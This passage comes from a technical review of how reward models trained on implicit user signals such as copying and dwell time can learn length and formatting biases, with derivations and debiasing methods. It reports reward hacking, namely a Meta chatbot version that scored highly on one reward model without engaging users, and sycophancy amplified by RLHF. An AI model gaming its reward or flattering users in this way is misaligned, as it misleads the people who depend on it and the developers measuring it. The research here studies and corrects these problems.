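ImplicitRM did much better than the naive baseline, but only slightly better than the best of the 15 or so other methods. Its advantage over the baseline was largest when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, the gap in $R^2$ was about 0.65 when 10% of liked responses produced a copy and about 0.10 when 90% did.

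The researchers also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train language models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.93 for safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, when trained with ImplicitRM, and 0.84 when trained with the naive reward model. Another language model judged whether each response was safe.

The researchers simulated copying in a way that limits what these results show. They set the probability that a user was disposed to act at $0.5^{1-Y^*}$, where $Y^*$ is the true preference, so it was 1 for a liked response and 0.5 for a disliked one. They then randomly removed or restored copying records until a chosen share of the liked responses had one.

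A disliked response never produces a copy, so the 0.5 does not affect the records. The simulation chose at random which liked responses were copied, regardless of subject or length, so it leaves out the difference between factual answers and conversation that motivates ImplicitRM, as well as any tendency to copy long answers more than short ones.

When every liked response is equally likely to produce a copy, the naive model's main fault is that its scores are too low. If half of liked responses lead to a copy, responses with a 90% and a 60% chance of being liked have copy rates of 45% and 30%. The naive model ranks them correctly, but its low scores still reduce its $R^2$. Part of ImplicitRM's advantage may therefore come from correcting the overall level of the scores. The improvement in safety after training suggests this isn't the whole explanation.

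Wang and colleagues also tried ImplicitRM without training the disposition network. $R^2$ fell from 0.311 to 0.219 on HelpSteer, and they conclude that disposition varies between responses. But in this simulation, the network could have helped simply by learning how common copying was overall.

### Why copying records can't separate liking from acting

Suppose users copy a response 20% of the time. Perhaps 80% like it and a quarter of those copy it, or perhaps 25% like it and 80% of those copy it. Both explanations give the same 20%, so data from more users would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't help choose between them. In statistical terms, the liking rate isn't identifiable from copying records alone.

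ImplicitRM's training procedure doesn't resolve this, because it leaves either set of starting estimates unchanged. If the networks start with 0.8 for liking and 0.25 for disposition, the procedure counts the 20% of users who copy the response as liking it and gives the other 80% a 75% probability of liking it. The updated estimate for liking is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, the same as before. If the starting values are swapped, users who don't copy get a 6.25% probability of liking the response, and the updated estimate is again the same as the starting one, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25.

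The two networks have interchangeable roles because they have the same structure, receive the same representation of the prompt and response, and can exchange outputs without changing the predicted copy rate. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) describes the same symmetry in search, where estimating examination from clicks mirrors estimating relevance. Search engines can break the symmetry by moving a document to another position, which changes its chance of being examined but not its relevance.

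In the earlier example, result A got clicks in 27% of searches in first position. If the search engine moves it to second position and its click rate falls to 12%, users must examine the second position 44% as often as the first (12/27). B's 20% click rate in second position then corresponds to 45% in first position, well above A's 27%. This calculation gives the relative appeal of the results, which is enough to rank them, but not how many people examine either position.

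*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) represents each position as a point and joins two points if at least one document has appeared in both positions for the same query. It shows that relevance is identifiable, up to a common scale, if and only if all the points are connected, directly or through other points. Positions 1 and 3, for example, don't need a document in common if each shares one with position 2.

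In one simulation, the network was in two separate pieces. Three standard methods predicted clicks almost perfectly, but their estimates of relevance had correlations of only 0.58 to 0.83 with the truth. A model can therefore fit behaviour almost exactly and still be wrong about what people like. Showing one document in a second position joined the pieces, and the correlations rose to between 0.98 and 1.

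Real search data can also fail this test. When Chen and colleagues distinguished 20,704 combinations of position and result type in a large search log, the network split into 2,900 pieces. In an extreme case they describe, every item has a unique presentation, so a model can score all items as equally relevant and attribute every difference in clicks to presentation.

Response length creates the same difficulty. Let $L$ be the length of response $x$, let $r(x)$ be the probability that users like it, and suppose that the disposition to act, $o(L)$, depends on length. For any positive function $h$ that keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1,

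$$r(x)\,o(L)=\big[r(x)\,h(L)\big]\times\big[o(L)/h(L)\big]$$

Both sides predict the same copy rate for every response, but depending on the choice of $h$, users can appear to like long responses more than short ones, less, or equally. Because each response has only one length, we can't compare the same response at different lengths, as we can compare the same document in different positions.

### Similar responses of different lengths

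Researchers can sometimes separate the effect of position from relevance without showing the same item in different positions. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, studied two-tower models, in which one network scores relevance, another scores position, and the sum of the scores determines the probability of a click. They proved that such a model can be approximately identifiable if documents with similar features appear in different positions and relevance changes smoothly with the features. In their simulations, models based on features recovered the effect of position even when the search engine never changed its rankings.

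A developer can't do the same with ImplicitRM by comparing similar responses of different lengths. Its networks read the whole text, which reveals its length, so two responses of very different lengths have different features. The developer could instead describe each response only by its subject, accuracy and tone, and then match long responses with short ones. But this assumes that length itself has no effect on how much people like a response, which is the point in question.

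Hager and colleagues also found that an identifiable model can still give wrong estimates if it leaves out something important. In one simulation, the search engine ranked documents using features that the click model didn't have, and the estimates of position bias were wrong. The errors grew as the search engine more consistently put the same documents in the same positions. Giving more weight to documents in positions where they rarely appeared reduced the added error, but only when the rankings had some randomness. The same problem could arise with AI responses if a chatbot gives longer answers to harder questions and the developer's model doesn't account for difficulty.

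### What would separate them

Randomising length, the obvious remedy, doesn't show whether users like longer answers more. Suppose a chatbot writes a 100-word and a 300-word version of each answer and shows each user one at random. Users copy 10% of the short versions and 20% of the long ones, so the longer version causes more copying. But users might like both versions equally often and be twice as likely to copy a long answer they like, perhaps because it is harder to remember. Or they might like the long version twice as often and be equally likely to copy an answer they like at either length.

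Randomising position works in search because position doesn't change the document, so researchers assume it doesn't change relevance. Trust bias shows that even this assumption isn't perfect. Randomising length would require assuming that the shorter and longer versions are equally likeable, which is doubtful if one of them contains filler or a useful example.

| What the developer adds | What it reveals | What remains unknown |
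|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen length | The total effect of the longer version on copying | How much of the effect comes from liking |
| A copy button that is randomly more or less prominent | How much prominence affects copying | Whether length affects the disposition to act |
| Random length, plus the assumption that length doesn't affect liking | How much users like each answer's content, relative to others | Whether the assumption is true |
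| Random length, plus explicit ratings from a random sample of users | How many users like each version, and so how many of those act | Whether the users who answer are representative |

Changing the copy button can't show whether long responses make people more disposed to copy. It compares the same response under two conditions, much as moving a document compares the same document in two positions. If long responses make people more disposed to copy under both conditions, the comparison cancels out that effect. Changing the button would be enough only if the disposition to act didn't depend on the response.

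The last row needs the fewest assumptions about length. Suppose users copied the short version 10% of the time and the long one 20% of the time. If 60% of the sampled users liked each version, 17% of satisfied users copied the short version and 33% copied the long one, so length changed only how likely satisfied users were to copy. If 30% liked the short version and 60% liked the long one, a third of satisfied users copied in both cases, and the copy rates differed because more users liked the long version. With 400 ratings for each version, the standard error of each liking rate would be about 2.5 percentage points.

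This calculation still assumes that people copy only responses they like, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that accidental copies would violate this assumption. A programmer who copies faulty code to ask a colleague what is wrong with it would also violate it. The developer can check by asking some of the users who copied a response whether they liked it. The developer should choose whom to ask at random, before they react, because people who volunteer feedback may be unusual. If most of those asked don't reply, the people who do may be unusual too.

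## How a confounded signal could teach a reward model to favour length

A chatbot that learns from reading times might pad its answers, because padding makes people read for longer. No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model on dwell time alone and then measured the length of the resulting chatbot's answers. The prediction therefore rests on an argument that experiments with related signals partly support and partly contradict.

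### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. At equal quality, longer responses produce a higher signal.
2. Developers turn the signal into training labels without fully correcting for length.
3. The reward model learns the effect of length along with the effect of quality.
4. Training a language model on that reward makes its responses longer.

Signals differ in whether they favour longer responses. Dwell time probably does, since extra words take time to read. Edit counts can favour shorter responses, because a longer draft gives people more to correct. Some of the reply signals that Pang and colleagues tested made BlenderBot's messages longer, and others made them slightly shorter. The argument is therefore strongest for dwell time and total gaze time.

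Developers also know about length bias and can correct for it. Han and colleagues made sure the scores of their heart-predicting reward model correlated only weakly with length. The chatbot version with a moderate weight on hearts then wrote responses 1% longer than the baseline's, and the version with the most weight wrote responses 2% shorter. This is good evidence that training on labels from users' reactions doesn't have to lengthen answers.

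But the team corrected only for a trait it was watching. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The share of the chatbot's messages containing the word rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the heavy one, nearly four times the baseline.

A complete correction for length is also hard to define, because some good answers need more words. Suppose each word adds 0.2 seconds to dwell time regardless of quality. A developer who subtracts 0.15 seconds per word leaves a quarter of the effect in the labels, and one who subtracts 0.25 seconds creates a bias towards short answers.

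If the labels favour length, the reward model that predicts them best will favour it too. A reward model might in principle learn quality and ignore length, but more data won't make that happen, because it only removes noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same point about shifts in judgement that come from the rater's own state, and traces how such a shift can pass through the reward model into the language model.

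It is less certain how much weight the reward model will give to length. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that many reward functions can explain the same preference data, however large the sample. If the better answers in the data are usually longer, a reward model can fit the choices by scoring quality, length or a mixture of the two. It may therefore rely on length either more or less than the labels warrant.

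Finally, developers penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point, and they often add other rewards that may discourage length. The penalty limits how much longer the answers can get, but it applies whether the extra length is padding or improvement.

### How much longer would the answers get?

Suppose a developer compares responses A and B and labels as the winner whichever one the signal favours. Let $\Delta q$ be A's lead in quality and $\Delta L$ its lead in words. The log-odds of A winning are the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's. Assume that

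$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}=\alpha\,\Delta q+\beta\,\Delta L$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of one point of quality and $\beta$ the weight of one word. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores. With enough data, the fitted reward is therefore

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\,q(x,y)+\beta\,L(y)+c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of each comparison, but the reward model learns the full $\beta L$ term from the labels.

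Next, the developer trains the language model. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty:

$$E_{\pi}[r(x,y)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward:

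$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Now assume that the starting model's lengths follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that length is independent of quality. Quality then drops out of the calculation for length, which leaves

$$p^*(L)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{(L-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\beta L}{\tau}\right)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{(L-\mu-\beta\sigma^2/\tau)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

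This is a normal distribution with the same spread as before, but its mean is higher by $\beta\sigma^2/\tau$.

With $\beta=0.005$ per word, $\sigma=80$ words and $\tau=0.5$, the mean length rises by $0.005\times6400/0.5=64$ words. If the starting average is 200 words, answers become about a third longer. Yet the bias in the labels is mild, since a response with 100 extra words beats an equally good one only 62% of the time. If we draw two equally good responses from the starting model at random, the longer one wins about 61% of the time.

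Doubling $\beta$ or halving $\tau$ doubles the rise. Doubling $\sigma$ quadruples it, because a model whose answers vary more in length already writes more long answers that training can favour. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing the strength of the penalty by that constant. Two reward models that rank all responses identically can therefore lengthen answers by different amounts.

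Dwell time can produce weights of this size. If the response with the longer dwell time wins, the earlier figures (4 seconds per point of quality, 0.2 seconds per word and a random error of 40 seconds) give an $\alpha$ of about 0.12 and a $\beta$ of about 0.006, so 20 words count as much as one point of quality. If quality has a standard deviation of one point, training with $\tau=0.5$ raises quality by about a quarter of a point and adds about 77 words.

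Collecting more readings of each response would make this worse. If 25 people read each response and the developer compares average times, the random error falls to a fifth and both weights become five times as large. The labels are then more consistent, but with the same $\tau$ they also favour length five times as strongly.

### When length and quality are related

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general result about traits and rewards. When the training pressure is weak, the average level of a trait changes by approximately its covariance with the reward, divided by $\tau$. The covariance is measured among the starting model's own responses. For length and quality that follow a joint normal distribution, this is exact at any pressure:

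$$\text{rise in mean length}=\frac{\beta\sigma^2+\alpha\operatorname{Cov}(q,L)}{\tau}$$

Suppose $\alpha=1$, quality has a standard deviation of one point, and the other values are the same as in the 64-word example. If the correlation between quality and length is 0.3, answers get 112 words longer, and 48 of those words come from rewarding quality. If the correlation is −0.4, the two effects cancel and the average length doesn't change, although the reward still favours length. A developer therefore can't infer a length bias from longer answers alone, or rule one out because the average length stayed the same.

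Shapira and colleagues tested the link between reward and behaviour for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts as the number of samples grew, and less common on the others. The bias in the reward thus predicted whether agreement would rise or fall, though this result concerns agreement rather than length.

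### What the calculation leaves out

Response lengths can't be negative, and a few are often very large, so a normal distribution may understate the rise. If lengths followed a gamma distribution, which has a longer upper tail, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 80, the same $\beta$ and $\tau$ would add 94 words instead of 64. A cap on response length would reduce the rise.

People skim long answers or give up on them, so the 900th word probably adds less to dwell time than the 90th. If the labels stop favouring extra words beyond some length, a reward model that learns this will also stop rewarding them beyond that length.

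People also differ in how much they reward length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with what they rewarded in AI responses. Length carried more weight than any other feature, although the survey of priorities had not mentioned it. The more often participants asked for shorter responses in their other conversations, the less weight they gave length. A reward model trained on everyone's labels would combine these preferences, and could favour longer answers even for people who want short ones.

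The calculation covers only one round of training. If a company retrains its model repeatedly, starting each round from the latest version, each round adds another 64 words, as long as $\beta$, $\sigma$ and $\tau$ stay the same.

It also assumes that the reward model fits unlimited data perfectly and that training reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues make the same assumptions and acknowledge that real systems depart from them, sometimes enough to change the predicted effect. Experiments with real reward models show how large the departures can be.

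### Early evidence from explicit preferences

Reward models can learn to favour length without any passive signals. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *A Long Way to Go*, using 7-billion-parameter language models and three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions. In Stack, votes on technical question-and-answer sites determine which answer is treated as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote the better and worse responses under different instructions, so the dataset contains no human choices.

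For each model, a group of simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models chose between answers the model gave before and after RLHF.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
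| Share of the reward gain not due to greater length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate the effect of length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward improved within each group. On WebGPT, the reward hardly improved within groups, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

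They then replaced the reward model with a simple formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. This length-only reward reproduced most or all of the improvement in win rate on every dataset.

The simulated annotators may favour longer answers, which would inflate these win rates but not fully explain them. On WebGPT, the model trained on the length-only reward won almost as often as the one trained on the learned reward, though its answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as long. It also won more often than the longest of eight samples from the starting model, which averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model lengthened its answers by making them more descriptive. Some of the added length may therefore have been useful.

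These experiments also show that a reward model can rely on length far more than the labels seem to warrant. In the WebGPT data, people preferred the longer answer only 56% of the time, yet the reward correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers tracked individual pairs during training, the models' predictions remained uncertain for most of them. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response. Length is easy to learn, so a reward model may depend on it when the other differences between responses are subtle.

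Balancing the training pairs by length eliminated the correlation between reward and length on Stack, and the trained model's answers became shorter than the starting model's. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Another of their experiments roughly tests the formula $\beta\sigma^2/\tau$. Singhal and colleagues tripled the strength of the penalty, which should cut the added length to a third. On WebGPT, it fell further, from 130 tokens to 20. On Stack, it fell only from 54 to 47, and on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. Stack answers were already near the maximum length, and training may not have reached the optimum. Still, the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

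### Meta's models of user signals

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a language model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to use the characters more.

The team trained separate models to predict five user reactions to a message. One reaction, whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, was a passive signal. The other four were deliberate: a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down and written feedback.

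The thumbs-up models favoured verbose responses over clarifying questions. Nie and colleagues observed that users often skipped the thumbs up when the character asked an early clarifying question, then gave it to the concrete answer that followed. The question may have made the good answer possible, but the thumbs up was recorded only for the answer. Nie and colleagues don't report the size of this preference.

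This bias comes from when people press the button, whereas the one in dwell time arises because long answers take longer to read. Correcting for reading time would therefore not remove it. Its effect on length can also vary. Han and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's chatbot on hearts, and these asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, but their responses were about as long.

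Nie and colleagues found other confounds in the user-signal models. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest response.

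The twelfth version of the language model had learned to score well on one reward model without becoming more engaging, and its failure made the team more cautious about optimisation in general. That reward model, trained on user conversations, scored the version's responses higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal test conversations, scored them higher in only 43.7%. In a week-long test with real users, people used the model about as often as before, and active users used it 2.9% less.

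For these reasons, Meta kept the user-signal models out of direct reinforcement learning. It used two of them, for continuing the conversation and for thumbs up, only as extra scores in rejection sampling. In this method, existing models write several responses to a prompt, and the next model learns to imitate the highest-scoring one.

Rejection sampling limits how much longer responses can get, because it can only choose among responses that existing models write. Suppose that lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 80 words and the developer keeps one of four responses. Always keeping the longest adds about 82 words on average, and choosing by a score that correlates at 0.5 with length adds about 41. Repeating the selection with each new version of the model would raise the limit. Direct reinforcement learning has no such limit, because the model can keep changing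 in whatever way increases its reward.

Average response length stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens throughout development. But Meta restricted the length differences in its preference pairs, monitored length at every stage of training and penalised very long responses, so the stable average doesn't show that the bias was harmless.

An experiment with emojis suggests that if a chatbot's answers get longer during training, the cause may lie outside the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so the reward model could not reward them directly. The average number of emojis in a response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the language model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

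### Contrary evidence from IFLLM

The IFLLM study appears to contradict the argument. Chang and colleagues used cursor and gaze features to help predict workers' choices, which raised accuracy from about 55% to 64%. The language models trained with the help of these predictions then wrote shorter answers.

The gain in accuracy is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features for their random forest using all 695 comparisons, including the ones on which they later tested it. With all the features, accuracy was 61%.

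In the random forest, the behavioural features also carried much more weight than response length, which is often the strongest feature in reward models that use only text. However, some behavioural features contain information about length. One records the furthest character in the response that a worker looked at, which can't exceed the response's length. Chang and colleagues describe it as an effective response length. A predictor that relies on this feature may still be using length indirectly.

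To see whether better predictions led to better answers, the researchers trained eight language models of roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the responses in the dataset, then used DPO to train it on pairs in which either the workers or a reward model had picked the winner. GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers to 300 test questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows the average changes from before to after DPO.

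| What picked the winner in each pair | Change in length | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|
| The workers' own choices | −9% | +0.11 |
| Reward model with text only | −1% | +0.12 |
| Random forest with cursor features | −11% | +0.35 |
| Random forest with gaze features | −11% | +0.11 |
| Random forest with both | −10% | +0.19 |

The answers became shorter in every case, and the cursor features produced the largest improvement in quality. In a small check on 30 questions, human raters also scored one of the language models higher overall after training with both kinds of features. They found its answers more relevant but, if anything, slightly less informative.

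These results show that a developer can use behavioural data without lengthening answers, but the reward model used behaviour as an input and the workers' choices as labels. If a worker spent a minute on a padded answer and then chose the other one, the padded answer was still labelled the loser. The argument about length applies to a different design, in which the minute itself would count in the padded answer's favour.

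The workers' choices probably explain most of the shortening too. Training on those choices directly, without cursor or gaze data, made answers 9% shorter. The difference between that 9% and the 11% for cursor features is less than two standard errors if we treat the two averages as independent.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement in quality came from the cursor data. The reward models gave a confidence estimate for each prediction, and the researchers used a version of DPO that gives confident predictions more weight. The workers' explicit choices came with no confidence estimate, so the models trained on them used ordinary DPO. Chang and colleagues think this is why the explicit choices did no better. Greater accuracy didn't guarantee better answers, since adding gaze to the cursor features raised accuracy from 63% to 64% but roughly halved the gain in quality.

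IFLLM contains the data for a more direct test. A researcher could label the response in each pair that the worker viewed for longer as the winner, train one model on those labels and another on the workers' choices, and compare the lengths of the models' answers to the same questions. If the argument is right, the model trained on viewing time should write longer answers.

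## Detecting the bias and removing it

IFLLM can't show how much of a longer viewing time comes from length, because the two responses in each pair came from different models and differed in content as well as length. To measure the effect of length, a developer has to vary the length of an answer while keeping its content fixed, and randomly assign raters to the versions.

### A randomised padding test

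Suppose a developer has 200 prompts and a good short answer to each. The test could run as follows:

1. Write a padded version of each answer that makes the same points in about three times as many words. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, lengthen answers with filler, redundant words and repeated sentences, and the same edits would work here.
2. Write a third version that is short but leaves out a necessary step, to see how each signal responds to quality.
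3. Check that the padded version has the same formatting as the short one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures style by counting paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks, which is easy to do for both versions.
4. Show each person one version of each answer, chosen at random, and let them leave whenever they like.
5. Log dwell time, scrolling, cursor movement, copying, edits and the next message.
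6. Ask a random half of the people to rate each answer after reading it. Comparing them with the other half shows whether expecting a question changes how people read.

The developer then fits the same equation to each signal:

$$S_{ij}=u_i+m_j+\delta Z_{ij}+\gamma M_{ij}+e_{ij}$$

$S_{ij}$ is the signal from person $i$ on answer $j$, $u_i$ represents the person's habits, $m_j$ represents the answer, and $e_{ij}$ is random error. $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if the person saw the padded version, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if they saw the version with the missing step. $\delta$ is the effect of padding and $\gamma$ is the effect of the missing step, both relative to the short, complete answer. Because versions are assigned at random, differences in expertise don't bias either estimate. Including $u_i$ compares each person with themselves, which reduces noise.

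If padding adds 20 seconds to dwell time and the missing step takes away 5, dwell time rewards padding far more than completeness. An effect of that size is easy to detect, because with a random error of 40 seconds per reading and 1,000 independent readings of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 seconds. The developer needs more data for copying, about 3,800 readings of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the copy rate from 10% to 12%.

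The result applies only to the kind of padding in the test. People may skim obvious filler, in which case $\delta$ understates how much time useful words would add. Another limitation is that participants read answers to other people's questions. A live version of the test could avoid this by generating a short and a padded answer to each new request, but nobody could check the padding before a user saw it.

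### When the ratings favour length too

If padding raises dwell time but not the ratings, dwell time has a bias that the ratings don't share. If it raises both, they share the bias, so their agreement doesn't show that either is accurate. Suppose the padded version has the longer dwell time in 90% of pairs and the better rating in 80%, and nothing else connects the two measures. They will agree on $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$ of pairs, even though the versions have the same content.

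A shared bias could also explain one of the IFLLM results. Chang and colleagues found that the further workers read into a response, the more likely they were to prefer it, and they suggest that people finish what they like. But people can read further into a longer response, so the same pattern could appear if workers tend to prefer longer responses.

To test whether dwell time and ratings share a bias, the developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the answer. For the router question, the developer could record how many participants succeed in resetting a router using the answer. If padding raises dwell time and ratings but not the success rate, both measures probably share a bias. For mathematics, the developer can check whether the answer is correct.

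### Counterfactual pairs

The padding test measures bias in a signal. Other methods start from a reward model that already has the bias. Kim and colleagues retrain it on pairs that separate content from length, which they call counterfactual data augmentation. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response, A, was longer than the other, B:

1. GPT-4o mini rewrites each response with the same meaning but about the length of the other one. If A has 300 words and B has 100, the new version A′ makes A's points in about 100 words.
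2. GPT-4o mini also writes versions with the same length but different content. For example, A″ is as long as A but has fewer details or altered facts.
3. A classifier discards rewrites that didn't change or preserve the content as intended.
4. A reward model scores the originals and the rewrites. If it prefers A to B but B to A′, its preference has flipped. A pair counts as length-biased if more than half of these comparisons flip.
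5. For the length-biased pairs, the reward model trains on examples in which B beats A′ and A beats A″.

By this measure, 47% of the pairs were length-biased. Some of the flips may have other causes, because cutting an answer from 300 words to 100 can remove something useful and make A′ worse than B. Rewriting answers without changing their length would show how many flips come from the rewriting itself. The label that B beats A′ also comes from a reward model, not a person.

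Kim and colleagues then used the retrained reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter language model. They used a language model to judge the trained model's answers against those of Llama 2 7B Chat. They compared the result with ODIN, an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality.

| Training | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Average length (original reward model = 100) |
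|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 25.7% | 17.0% | 101 |
| Original reward model | 28.5% | 19.0% | 100 |
| ODIN | 11.3% | 12.2% | 50 |
| Reward model retrained on counterfactual pairs | 32.6% | 37.2% | 55 |

The answers became much shorter and won more often. Brevity alone doesn't explain this, because ODIN's answers were even shorter and did much worse.

The reward model itself performed close to chance. On pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter response, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, so it no longer favoured the longer response but could not reliably pick the one people preferred. It averaged 51% on the first version of RewardBench. It is therefore unclear which property of the new scores improved the language model.

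### Removing a direction from the reward model

*One Bias After Another* corrects a reward model without retraining it. Before its final layer, a reward model represents each response as a long list of numbers, $h$. The method takes correct answers to school mathematics questions in concise and wordy versions, and finds the average difference between the two. This gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1, which the method then removes from every response:

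$$p=\frac{\bar h_{\text{wordy}}-\bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert\bar h_{\text{wordy}}-\bar h_{\text{concise}}\rVert} \qquad\qquad h'=h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

If $h$ were (3, 4) and $p$ pointed along the first coordinate, $h'$ would be (0, 4), and the final layer could no longer use the first coordinate.

The study tested this on five reward models. An older one based on DeBERTa gave higher scores to wordy correct answers, but several newer ones had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length, and the models sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Removing the direction narrowed the gap between concise and wordy answers for both kinds of model.

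The correction also worked on other kinds of prompts. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and the DeBERTa model's reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to general requests, the length-corrected win rate improved for four of the five models. That test used directions built from similar general requests, because the mathematical direction may not suit every kind of prompt.

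The same approach worked for some biases but not others:

| Bias | Size before correction | After removing a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Favours wordy answers in one model, concise ones in several others | Smaller |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average when the correct answer sounds unsure | Smaller |
| Position in a list of options | Results vary by 2 to 28% between positions | Smaller in three of the five models |
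| Agreement with a user's wrong answer | 24 to 63% of cases | Persists, unless the model also loses useful agreement |
| Style of particular language models | Correlations with reward of about 0.1 on average, up to 0.4 for individual models | Persists, because style is entangled with content |

A bias toward agreement is hard to remove because agreeing is the right response when the user is right, so the direction that carries the bias also carries useful information. Length could pose the same problem on open-ended questions, where correctness is harder to hold fixed than in mathematics.

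Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, would have passed the study's statistical test.

### Correcting formatting bias

A small share of bad labels can teach a reward model to favour formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added training pairs in which a formatted response was preferred to a plain one with the same words. The labels favoured bold text in 0.7% of the training pairs and lists in 1.4%, but the resulting reward model preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Only the formatting could explain the labels on the added pairs, which may be why so few examples had such a large effect. The paper's correction brought both preference rates close to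 50%.

RM-Bench is a common test for this bias. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), it presents responses in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold. The correct response has the richer style in the Easy split, the incorrect response has it in the Hard split, and the styles match in the Normal split. A reward model that always chose the richer style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

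Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, correct formatting bias with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable things, such as the markers for bold text. SteerRM works in three stages:

1. A language model writes 500 responses in Markdown, then copies them with only the markup removed.
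2. The method looks for features that are consistently more active on the Markdown versions, and selects the top ten.
3. It sets those features to zero whenever the reward model scores a response.

The results below are averages over six reward models.

| Split | Before | After SteerRM |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The small change on Normal suggests that the reward models could still judge content. A 30-point gap between Easy and Hard remains, down from 42. SteerRM doesn't target length, and the correct answer is also shorter than the incorrect one in two of the three kinds of Hard pair.

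A newer method covers length and formatting together. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change only the weights $w$ of the reward model's final layer. For each of seven traits, including length, formatting and emoji use, they estimate the direction $C$ in which the internal representation changes with the trait. They then reduce the weight on that direction:

$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

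Setting $\lambda=0$ leaves the score unchanged, and setting $\lambda=1$ removes its dependence on that direction. For a new dataset, BiasReducer identifies the traits that most affect the scores and applies the edits for those traits. It can do this without data on which responses people preferred.

BiasReducer raised the average accuracy of five reward models on RM-Bench's Hard split from 52.5% to 60.8%. Language models trained with the edited reward models also wrote shorter answers than those trained with the originals. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original reward model and 285 after training with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers slightly higher after training with the edited reward model, at 4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29. A Llama model's answers averaged 291 words with the edited reward model and 318 with the original,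 and their quality scores were almost the same.

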